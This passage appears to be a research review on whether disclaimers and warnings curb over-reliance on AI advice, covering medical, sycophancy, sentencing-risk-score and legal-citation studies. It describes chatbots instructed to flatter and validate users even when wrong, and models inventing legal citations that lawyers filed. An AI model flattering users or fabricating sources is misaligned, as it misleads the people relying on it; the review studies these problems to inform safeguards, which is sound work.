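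The disclaimer may have had another benefit. On the logic questions, participants overall gained more confidence when they chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's than when they chose correctly. But in the disclaimer group, following wrong advice raised confidence less than following right advice did (p = 0.04). A user who feels less sure after following bad advice is more likely to go back and check, if the work allows it. Participants in this experiment could not question the chatbot or look anything up. The median participant finished in under ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues doubt that a fixed disclaimer would keep its effect over long-term use.

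### The ChatGPT line and medical diagnosis

Medical students are closer than crowd workers to the clinicians a hospital wants a disclaimer to protect. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested OpenAI's wording on 186 fourth-year students. For each of three short cases, the students chose between two diagnoses. They then saw feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that always disagreed with their choice and explained why the other diagnosis was correct. One randomly chosen group saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other saw none. All the students could then change their diagnosis.

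Students changed it in 15.3% of cases without the warning and in 15.9% with it. This is the most relevant test of a bare disclaimer so far, because the participants had medical training, read a written rationale and made a decision instead of giving a rating.

The experiment still does not show that the warning fails to prevent over-reliance. The researchers deliberately wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. They measured how much advice students took, so they could not have detected whether the warning helped students reject bad advice and accept good advice.

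The estimate is also imprecise. The odds of changing a diagnosis were 1.09 times as high with the warning, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 2.59. Applied to the starting rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds very roughly to rates from 8% to 32%, so the data are compatible with the warning either halving or doubling the number of changes.

The students had little over-reliance for a disclaimer to correct. The weight they gave the advice averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in an earlier meta-analysis of advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues infer that ChatGPT's credibility with these students was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. The radiologists in the mammography experiment would have been a better group to test a disclaimer on, because they followed wrong suggestions far too readily.

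One result hinted that the warning affected students' reasoning. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. The difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It may be worth following up for hospitals that want doctors to record why they reject a recommendation.

### Lower trust, similar choices

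The students in Kıyak and colleagues' study distrusted the AI from the start. In other experiments, people began with more trust and a warning reduced it, so they can show whether lower trust changes people's choices.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them even when they are wrong. The 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. For three of the four groups, a banner stayed above the chat throughout:

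- The mildest banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human".
- The next one warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The strongest added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot and its perceived objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but left participants about as sure that they had been in the right and no more inclined to apologise or make amends.

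Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive the AI and how far it influences them. The gap may be narrower than their title suggests. With the strongest warning, perceived objectivity fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and participants' belief that they were in the right fell by 0.09. The second fall was not significant, but its confidence interval extends to 0.20, beyond the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The warning may therefore have slightly weakened the chatbot's influence, and its effect on perceptions was also small.

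All these outcomes were ratings, and nobody checked whether participants apologised. The chatbot also offered sympathy, whereas a medical system would give a recommendation with reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy works by making people feel understood and validated, and the warnings did not reduce those feelings. A heatmap or a list of risk factors doesn't make clinicians feel this way, so a warning might affect them more, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

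Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested a much more detailed warning. They showed 500 American adults five prepared conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. The baseline group saw only "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other participants first worked through a series of cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user wrote that they and their partner wanted to start a family, and the chatbot assumed the partner was a husband.

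The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. But the cards did not significantly change participants' confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, which averaged 3.97 with the bare disclaimer and 3.85 with the cards. Many participants wrote that they would be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

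Zhou and colleagues treat greater confidence as a goal, but confidence is not a reliable sign of good decisions. In the baseline group, the participants who knew least about language models were the most confident, so a warning that made some of them less confident might be an improvement. The researchers did not measure any decisions that could show whether it was. Every participant also saw some kind of warning, so the experiment compares a long warning with a short one and cannot show how the short one compares with no warning.

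*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) offers more encouraging evidence for warnings, though again only in ratings. A warning lowered readers' ratings of the accuracy of hallucinations, meaning false content that a language model has made up, but not their ratings of genuine content. The warned readers were therefore better at telling the two apart, although they still found it difficult. But the researchers had asked them to judge accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues point out that people using a chatbot to complete a task seldom stop to ask whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

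### Disclaimers on good and bad medical advice

A medical disclaimer should above all send people to a doctor when the chatbot's advice is bad. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 chatbot replies about chest pain, rashes, headaches with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. The replies gave brief advice with little reasoning, and seven carried a disclaimer. The researchers judged ten replies accurate and five inaccurate. Participants rated whether they would follow the advice and whether they would seek a second opinion.

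Between 50% and 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion on replies with a disclaimer, compared with a reported 41% to about 88% for replies without one. The 41% figure is doubtful because the article also reports that, for replies without a disclaimer, at most 20.9% of participants were neutral and at most 15.7% disagreed, which would leave at least 63% in agreement. With or without that figure, the ranges overlap too much to show any effect of the disclaimers.

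These figures could easily hide an effect of the disclaimer. Only one of the five inaccurate replies carried one. That reply told a user with heartburn to ignore the problem, and 89% of participants wanted a second opinion. But 77% disagreed that the advice was accurate, so they had good reason to want a second opinion even without a disclaimer. An inaccurate reply about a rash prompted about as many people to look elsewhere, and it had no disclaimer. In both cases, people were probably reacting to the advice itself.

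The more worrying reply attributed a headache with visual disturbance to probable eye strain or dehydration, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate. A disclaimer is meant to help those people, but this reply had none. The disclaimers also varied in wording, from a reminder that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion to a statement that an AI cannot diagnose. All participants saw the replies in the same order. Denecke and Gabarron rightly call the study exploratory. Its figures do not show that disclaimers are useless in medicine, but they give a hospital no reason to rely on one.

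### Explaining why AI makes mistakes

A bare disclaimer gives users no reason to doubt the AI, so an obvious improvement is to include a reason. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, most of the 603 American participants read a one-sided article, written mostly by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone.

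One group read a 174-word passage before the article. The passage explained that language models pick up biases from the human text they learn from and can produce false claims because they cannot distinguish accurate information from inaccurate information. Another group read only ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, placed after the article. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about trickle-down economics and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

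The passage lowered trust in AI-generated information, while the standard line had no significant effect. Neither reduced agreement with the article's claims. For each warning, the data were five to six times as likely if it had no effect on agreement as if it had one. Spearing and colleagues also found that the article was about as persuasive when it carried a human author's name. This fits the experiment Sánchez cites on wrong advice to physicians.

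In the second experiment, with 620 participants, the researchers tried to make the explanation more effective by lengthening it to 301 words and warning that AI can invent experts, quotations and statistics. The new article contained such inventions, including a nonexistent professor. Trust fell again. Agreement with the article's claims also fell slightly, but not significantly (p = 0.071).

Another group read no warning before the article but read a 77-word correction after it. The correction contained the main criticisms of the theory and a statement that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. It did lower agreement (p = 0.008), but was not significantly better than the explanation in a direct comparison. Participants who read both the explanation and the correction agreed with the claims about as much as people who had never seen the misleading article.

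Spearing and colleagues suggest that the explanation made readers more sceptical, but that readers did not know enough economics to find the flaws. Zhou and colleagues' results are compatible with that. Some of their participants also saw cards explaining how language models work, for instance that they generate text by probability and cannot always trace a statement to its source. These cards had no significant effect on trust or confidence. Readers can know why AI makes mistakes in general without knowing whether a particular answer is wrong.

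Timing may account for part of the difference in trust, because the explanation came before the article and the disclaimer after it. Spearing and colleagues also measured reliance as a rating of agreement, which partly reflects the economic views people already held. Doctors, unlike most of the participants, often know enough to find a flaw once something prompts them to look. An explanation of why AI errs might therefore work better for doctors, but these experiments did not include any.

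Hospitals can't simply switch to corrections, either. The researchers had to know that the article was misleading before they could write the 77 words, but when a doctor reads a wrong AI diagnosis, nobody has yet found the mistake.

### The claim that disclaimers raise trust

Some critics argue that disclaimers do harm, because an AI that admits its limits seems honest and people trust it more. If so, hospitals should remove their disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) bases this argument on a survey of 52 people, most of them highly educated. Respondents rated short texts on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without, but did not make any decisions.

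The survey cannot support the claim in its title. The position and prominence of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much respondents said it had influenced them. On a five-point scale, they rated its influence at 3.40 when it was in bold at the end of the text, 3.26 when it was a banner at the top, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Respondents who saw no disclaimer could not have been influenced by one, so the ratings mostly measure something other than the disclaimer's influence.

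The claim about honesty comes from written comments, including one from a respondent who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Such a comment shows that the reaction exists, but not how common it is. Testing the claim would require comparing trust in texts with and without a disclaimer. Todkar's reported averages instead compare trust by subject and by whether the text used persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend".

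Experiments that did compare groups do not support the claim. Ibrahim and colleagues' mildest banner left trust unchanged, and the explicit ones reduced it. Bo and colleagues' participants found the advice less helpful when it came with the disclaimer. Spearing and colleagues tried to raise trust with 169 words on the strengths of AI and the safeguards companies had built in, but trust did not rise.

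The idea has some indirect support, however. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI advice because they wrongly felt they understood the system. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certificates raised people's trust in a system before they used it and made them less vigilant. Certificates are endorsements, but a disclaimer can combine an endorsement with a warning, as in "This clinically validated system may occasionally make errors." It would be better to leave the endorsement out.

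Disclaimers are more likely to do harm through the organisations that display them. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that labels which change opinions without changing influence may give a false sense of protection.

### What wording can and cannot do

A good disclaimer gives the user something to do, such as "Look at the heart tracing before you accept a diagnosis of a clot," which takes a doctor only a moment. "AI can make mistakes" just describes the system. Denecke and Gabarron also recommend giving patients an instruction. One of their replies about chest pain first told the user to call emergency services immediately, then added that the advice did not replace medical care. Bo and colleagues' sentence also began with an instruction and did better than most, but nobody has tested whether the instruction was the reason.

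A disclaimer can also name the cases in which the system is known to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in three domains in which short accounts of where an AI tended to go wrong helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. They consider these accounts more promising than a general warning, although the evidence is limited. A fixed notice has room for one or two such facts, such as a tendency to miss small fractures in children. Someone has to measure the failures first and update the notice when the model changes.

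If the system shows explanations, the notice should mention them. None of these experiments included a warning specifically about the explanation. Bo and colleagues' participants and Kıyak and colleagues' students read a written rationale, but their warnings were about the information or ChatGPT as a whole. A hospital could write, "The coloured areas may not show what the score was based on." This would cover a fault that "AI can make mistakes" leaves out. Whether it would change anyone's decision is unknown.

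A disclaimer cannot give people the knowledge or time they need to find an error. It may not protect the organisation much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

None of this justifies removing disclaimers. Many companies have removed medical disclaimers from their chatbots, according to research that Denecke and Gabarron cite, but users are entitled to know a system's limits even if the knowledge rarely changes what they do. In a risk assessment, however, a hospital should assume that a general disclaimer prevents no wrong decisions until its own data show otherwise.

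## Warnings in court: risk scores for judges and chatbots for lawyers

Since 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court has required that judges who receive an algorithm's prediction about an offender before sentencing also receive a written list of the algorithm's limitations. Two researchers later tested whether the required cautions change decisions. Lawyers who use chatbots have also received warnings from the products, courts and their own profession, yet some still file citations to cases that do not exist.

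### The Loomis case

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, both lesser charges. Before sentencing, the trial court received a background report that included scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime.

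According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the program draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and compares the defendant with a group of similar people. It then displays three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

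The background report already carried a disclaimer that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecution still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned them along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision.

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him as an individual, and that they took his sex into account.

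The court rejected all three arguments. It noted that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed with his scores, which recorded, for example, that police had arrested him 12 times. It held that a judge who weighs a score alongside other facts is still sentencing an individual. It also accepted that a tool would misclassify both men and women if it ignored the difference in their reoffending rates. The list was a partial explanation, since it showed Loomis what went into the scores but not how much each answer counted.

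The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any background report that includes COMPAS scores must state these limits, along with five cautions:

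- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS classifies too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
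- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections departments make decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges pass sentence.

These cautions are far more informative than "AI can make mistakes", but they are still a general disclaimer, because every defendant's report includes the same ones. None gives an error rate. Only the caution about minority offenders suggests which scores may be wrong and in which direction, but not by how much.

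The Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. The trial judge had said that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the court accepted that the scores had received little or no weight. Nobody can test the judge's statement, because the judge never decided the case without seeing the scores. The court expected the cautions to prevent violations of due process, so they can help keep the use of COMPAS lawful even if they never change a sentence.

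### Testing the Wisconsin cautions

*Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested the cautions on 878 Americans who had jury experience but were not lawyers. The participants considered 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years.

The cautions changed participants' estimates of how likely defendants were to reoffend and their confidence in their answers. They did not change bail decisions, and participants got no better at identifying who would reoffend. An estimate can change without changing the decision. For example, someone who refuses bail whenever the risk seems to exceed 50% might lower an estimate from 70% to 60% and still refuse. The cautions would have looked effective if the researchers had asked only for estimates.

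The researchers then varied the experiment to see whether something other than the cautions themselves explained the result:

| What participants received | Result |
|---|---|
| The cautions in easily accessible language | Essentially the same as with the court's wording |
| The same, plus a statement that the machine's accuracy was low | Essentially the same |
| The court's cautions, with no decision of their own before seeing the prediction | Bail decisions still unaffected |
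| A larger share of cases involving violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent reoffending | No change in the results |
| Feedback on what defendants had done, and payment for correct answers | A small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Participants followed the advice significantly less, but mainly where it was closer to the truth |

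The plain-language result suggests that legal wording was not the main obstacle. The low-accuracy result is more discouraging for anyone drafting a disclaimer, because stating how often a system fails seems an obvious improvement on saying that it may fail. But an overall error rate doesn't help people decide which predictions to reject. The third variation removed the first answer, in case answering before seeing the advice made people reluctant to change their minds. This made no difference to bail decisions.

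Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that the graphical warnings did change behaviour, but they made people less likely to follow advice mainly when it was right. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the advice is right in 50 of 100 disputed cases, and people without a warning follow it in 30 of those 50 cases and in 30 of the 50 where it is wrong. They get 50 cases right, 30 by following good advice and 20 by rejecting bad advice. If a warning made them more cautious in general, so that they followed 20 of each, they would still get 50 right. But if they followed 20 pieces of right advice and 28 of wrong advice, which is the kind of shift the study found, they would get only 42 right.

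It is not clear why the graphical warnings reduced reliance on good advice more than on bad advice. They were general, so they gave participants no way to identify the bad predictions. The finding comes from only one of several variations, which included feedback and payment, so it needs repeating before anyone concludes that vivid warnings generally backfire.

### How far the experiment applies to judges

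Judges have experience that jurors lack and must give reasons for their decisions, so they might make better use of the cautions. Or they might be more confident in their existing habits and ignore the cautions. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) explained in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* that they had used laypeople in an earlier experiment because judges differ in their experience with such tools and in local attitudes to jailing people, which would make it harder to isolate the effect of the advice. Using laypeople is a reasonable way to study cause and effect, but it leaves open how judges would respond.

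The stakes were also low. Participants' answers did not send anyone to jail, and a small payment does not motivate people as strongly as the fear of releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. The participants decided on bail, whereas the Wisconsin rule concerns sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence.

Participants saw a score without a full explanation of it, so the experiment tested warnings about the system, not warnings about the reasons for a score. If participants had seen which facts raised the score, a warning might have led them to check those facts against the case file, or it might have made no difference.

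People may also have relied too little on the advice for a warning to have much effect. In the 2019 experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a program's prediction with a reminder that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and then answered again. According to a later review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Paying them to follow the program made them follow it more, but paying them for correct predictions or telling them after each case whether the defendant had reoffended did not.

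The 2019 cases also show how a general caution can warn about the wrong kind of error. The Wisconsin caution about minority offenders concerns scores that are too high, but three-quarters of the program's errors in those 50 cases were failures to predict that someone would reoffend. A person who followed this program too closely would more often have erred by releasing someone who went on to commit a crime.

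### How judges use risk scores at work

Field studies suggest that many judges do not defer much to risk scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised field trial, which tested a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they would have reached many of the same decisions unaided, so that figure does not measure reliance. Their rates of wrongly predicting reoffending, and of failing to predict it, did not differ significantly from those of judges who received no recommendations.

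Other studies in the review found that judges often override the recommendations. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were increasingly deferring to it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance, but they caution that the good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

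If they are right, helping judges override the score in the right cases matters more than warning them to rely on it less. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Telling judges which facts help them improve on the score, and which do not, might therefore be more useful than another warning that the score has limits.

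Judges can also be biased. In Virginia, judges who departed from the tool's advice tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. Wisconsin rightly warns judges that COMPAS may be unfair to minority offenders, but a judge who disregards the score in response may replace one bias with another.

None of this field evidence isolates the effect of a warning. The randomised trial compared decisions made with and without a score. To test a caution, researchers would have to give every judge the score and add the caution to a randomly chosen half of the reports. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no such study, so there is no direct evidence on whether the Wisconsin cautions have changed any sentences.

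### Lawyers and invented citations

Lawyers can check a chatbot's citations in minutes, whereas judges cannot know at sentencing whether a risk score's prediction will come true. When a chatbot cites a case to support a rule of law, the case is part of its explanation, so an invented case gives the lawyer a false reason to believe the rule.

In the first famous incident, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers in June 2023 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists ten fabricated items for the case. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Two years later, he called that assumption naive (Willison, 2025).

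By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The count includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. Not every case led to a penalty.

Most of these cases do not involve lawyers either. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the database in October 2026 and found 1,492 American entries. Of these, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classified 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers. People who represent themselves may never have seen professional guidance, so the 587 American entries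 concerning lawyers are better evidence of how warnings affect professionals. There were 4 such entries in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

These lawyers had plenty of notice. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association told managing lawyers to set clear policies on generative AI and said that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. Court rules already made the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for its contents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new rule requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

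The disclaimers the lawyers saw on their screens are harder to determine, because Vaquill found that 466 of the 587 entries do not identify the tool. ChatGPT is the most common among those that do, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. The marketing for such products can conflict with disclaimers. Charlotin also tracked the marketing claims of legal technology companies, and according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), most overstated how well their products dealt with hallucinations and later backtracked, at least implicitly. UNC Law Library cites 2025 research in which leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

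A user can read and believe a warning but still fail to act on it because they misunderstand the product. Brinsa, in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who thought an AI platform was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked its own citations. She was wrong, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings. A lawyer with that belief could agree that all citations need checking but assume the software had already checked them.

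### How courts have responded

Courts have moved from warnings to penalties, although many people still receive only a warning. The lawyers in *Mata* had to pay $5,000. Among the American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 158 with a payment of more than one dollar and 116 with a professional sanction. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. These amounts combine fines with opponents' legal fees, so they do not measure the penalty for an invented citation alone.

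Some courts have recently gone well beyond fines. In June 2026, a federal appeals court ordered lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. A New York judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Charlotin's database also records errors that a decision-maker did not catch. A Québec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist.

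Being caught does not always make lawyers check properly. Masnick reports that lawyers for an American campaign group replaced a brief containing fake cases with a corrected version that contained more of them. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a Delaware lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. His firm, where he chaired the AI subcommittee, had adopted a policy on AI and trained over 200 members of staff. He had to pay $2,500 himself, but the court did not penalise the firm. He plainly knew that AI could make mistakes, and he knew which passages were wrong, but he did not reread the cases.

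### What the count can and cannot show

The database shows that warnings are not enough. Hundreds of lawyers have filed invented or misquoted authorities since *Mata* made the danger widely known, even though their profession requires them to check what they sign.

The count of court filings with invented citations cannot show that warnings have no effect, because it leaves out the lawyers who read a warning, looked up the citation and deleted it. The number of filings prepared with AI is also unknown. If courts found invented citations in 20 of 10,000 such filings one year and in 100 of 100,000 the next, the count would rise fivefold while the rate halved, from 0.2% to 0.1%. AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and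 opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting fakes, which would raise the count even if lawyers' behaviour had not changed.

Even if researchers knew the error rate, measuring the effect of a warning would require a comparison group of similar lawyers who had not received one. After *Mata*, probably few lawyers have heard nothing about the problem.

The recent decline in new cases calls for the same caution, because some of it may disappear as older decisions come to light. Robert reports 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. These add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the cumulative total from before 2026. At the end of December 2025, however, the database held only about 712 cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), so more than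 200 earlier cases seem to have been added after that date.

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, not to warnings or penalties. That is plausible, but models have not improved steadily. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports tests of eight generations of free ChatGPT models, in which GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its legal citations, significantly more than earlier models did. Later models may well do better, and the number of fake citations could then fall even if lawyers check no more carefully than before.

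## Warning about the particular case and making it easier to check

The lawyers who filed invented citations mostly knew that chatbots make them up, and the jurors who read the Wisconsin cautions knew that risk scores could be wrong. Nobody had told either group which citation or score to doubt. A case-specific warning is meant to supply that information, and it appears or changes depending on how doubtful the output is. Designers can also change the task instead of adding a warning, so that users find errors more easily or have to think before they see the advice.

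### What a case-specific warning needs

A warning that appears only on some cases, unlike one that appears on every case, can help people choose which advice to reject if it appears more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

The earlier example, in which the AI is right in 80 of 100 disputed cases, shows how good that signal has to be. Suppose a flag marks 15 of the 20 wrong answers, and users reject every flagged answer and treat the others as before. Suppose also that a precise flag wrongly marks 8 of the 80 right answers, while a cruder one wrongly marks 16.

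| | No flag | Precise flag | Cruder flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 80 | 54 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 1.25 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Right final answers | 68 | 71 | 65 |

Both flags make users far better at telling right advice from wrong, but only the precise one makes them more accurate overall. The cruder flag prevents 9 mistakes and causes 12. The break-even share is still 44%, but it now applies only to flagged cases, so a flag improves accuracy only if the AI is right in less than 44% of the cases it marks. The AI is right in 35% of the cases that the precise flag marks and in 52% of those that the cruder one marks.

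False alarms become a bigger problem when errors are rare. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 of every 100 outputs, and a warning light turns red for 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. About 70% of the red lights are then false alarms. If the AI were wrong half the time, as it is in many experiments, only 11% of the red lights would be false alarms. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may stop looking at the light. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites research on this "alert fatigue" among physicians.

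Users may also treat the absence of a flag as approval. If they do, they will accept more of the wrong answers that have no flag.

### A traffic light for ChatGPT's diagnoses

The best evidence for a case-specific warning comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which the physicians could consult or ignore. They planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. The trial's protocol, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes these errors as flaws in clinical reasoning, so the physicians apparently saw a written rationale as well as a diagnosis. The protocol also required at least ten hours of training in using a language model. An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in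 Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, examined whether wrong advice harms the diagnoses of physicians with such training.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues whenever they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks. The second, shown below it, was an accuracy rating for that recommendation, with a traffic light. Both the rating and the light were based on the average rating from three language models. Under the protocol, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

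In Qazi and colleagues' study, reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the benefit is probably real, but it could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

According to the registry record, which Syfrah (2026) reproduces, physicians earned up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis and further points for plausible alternatives, findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore raise their score without changing the diagnosis.

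The 7.6-point gain is also an average across cases with and without errors. Scores could have risen about 15 points on the three faulty recommendations and stayed the same on the others, or risen 20 points on the faulty ones and fallen about 5 on the sound ones. Because half the recommendations were wrong, even general caution might have raised the average. In a hospital where the AI is usually right, the same caution could lower it.

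The trial also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light, because the same physicians saw both. The benchmark figure is a general disclaimer with a number in it, and the light is a case-specific warning. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found that telling jurors about a program's low accuracy made essentially no difference, which suggests that the light caused most of the effect in this trial. But jurors considering bail are weak evidence about physicians making diagnoses. A trial with two more groups, one for each cue alone, could separate the two effects. It could also show whether the cues work best together, which is possible because the benchmark figure gives physicians something to compare each rating with.

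### When the rating models make the same mistake

This traffic light works only if the rating models catch the errors. According to the protocol, the three raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.1 had also given the advice. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had planted the errors and GPT-5.1 might well give a low rating to a flaw it had not produced. In a hospital, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own errors, so the overlap could matter more.

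Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 80% and GPT-5.1 gives its own wrong diagnosis a rating of 100%. The light turns red only if the other two models' ratings average less than 70%. If both models make the same mistake and rate it 90%, the three ratings average 93% and the light is orange. The doctor then sees a wrong diagnosis with a rating well above the benchmark, which is worse than seeing no rating.

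Three raters give more protection if they miss different errors. If each misses one error in five, all three will miss fewer than one in a hundred when their misses are unrelated, but one in five when they always miss the same ones. Models trained on similar text probably fall in between. Tests with planted errors can't show where, so before relying on a warning light, a hospital should collect genuine errors from its own system and count how many turn the light red.

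### Doubt that people see and ignore

An accurate signal helps only if people act on it. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Participants saw recommendations from real image-recognition models, sometimes with short videos about the system. One video gave a simple explanation of the recommendation by showing the probabilities or head counts behind it. Participants received no explicit warning, but for some of the wrong animal recommendations, the video showed very low and nearly equal probabilities for both animals.

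| Recommendation | Rejected in the animal task | Rejected in the crowd task |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Wrong, with nothing unusual about it | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong, with visible grounds for doubt | 28.4% | 40.6% |

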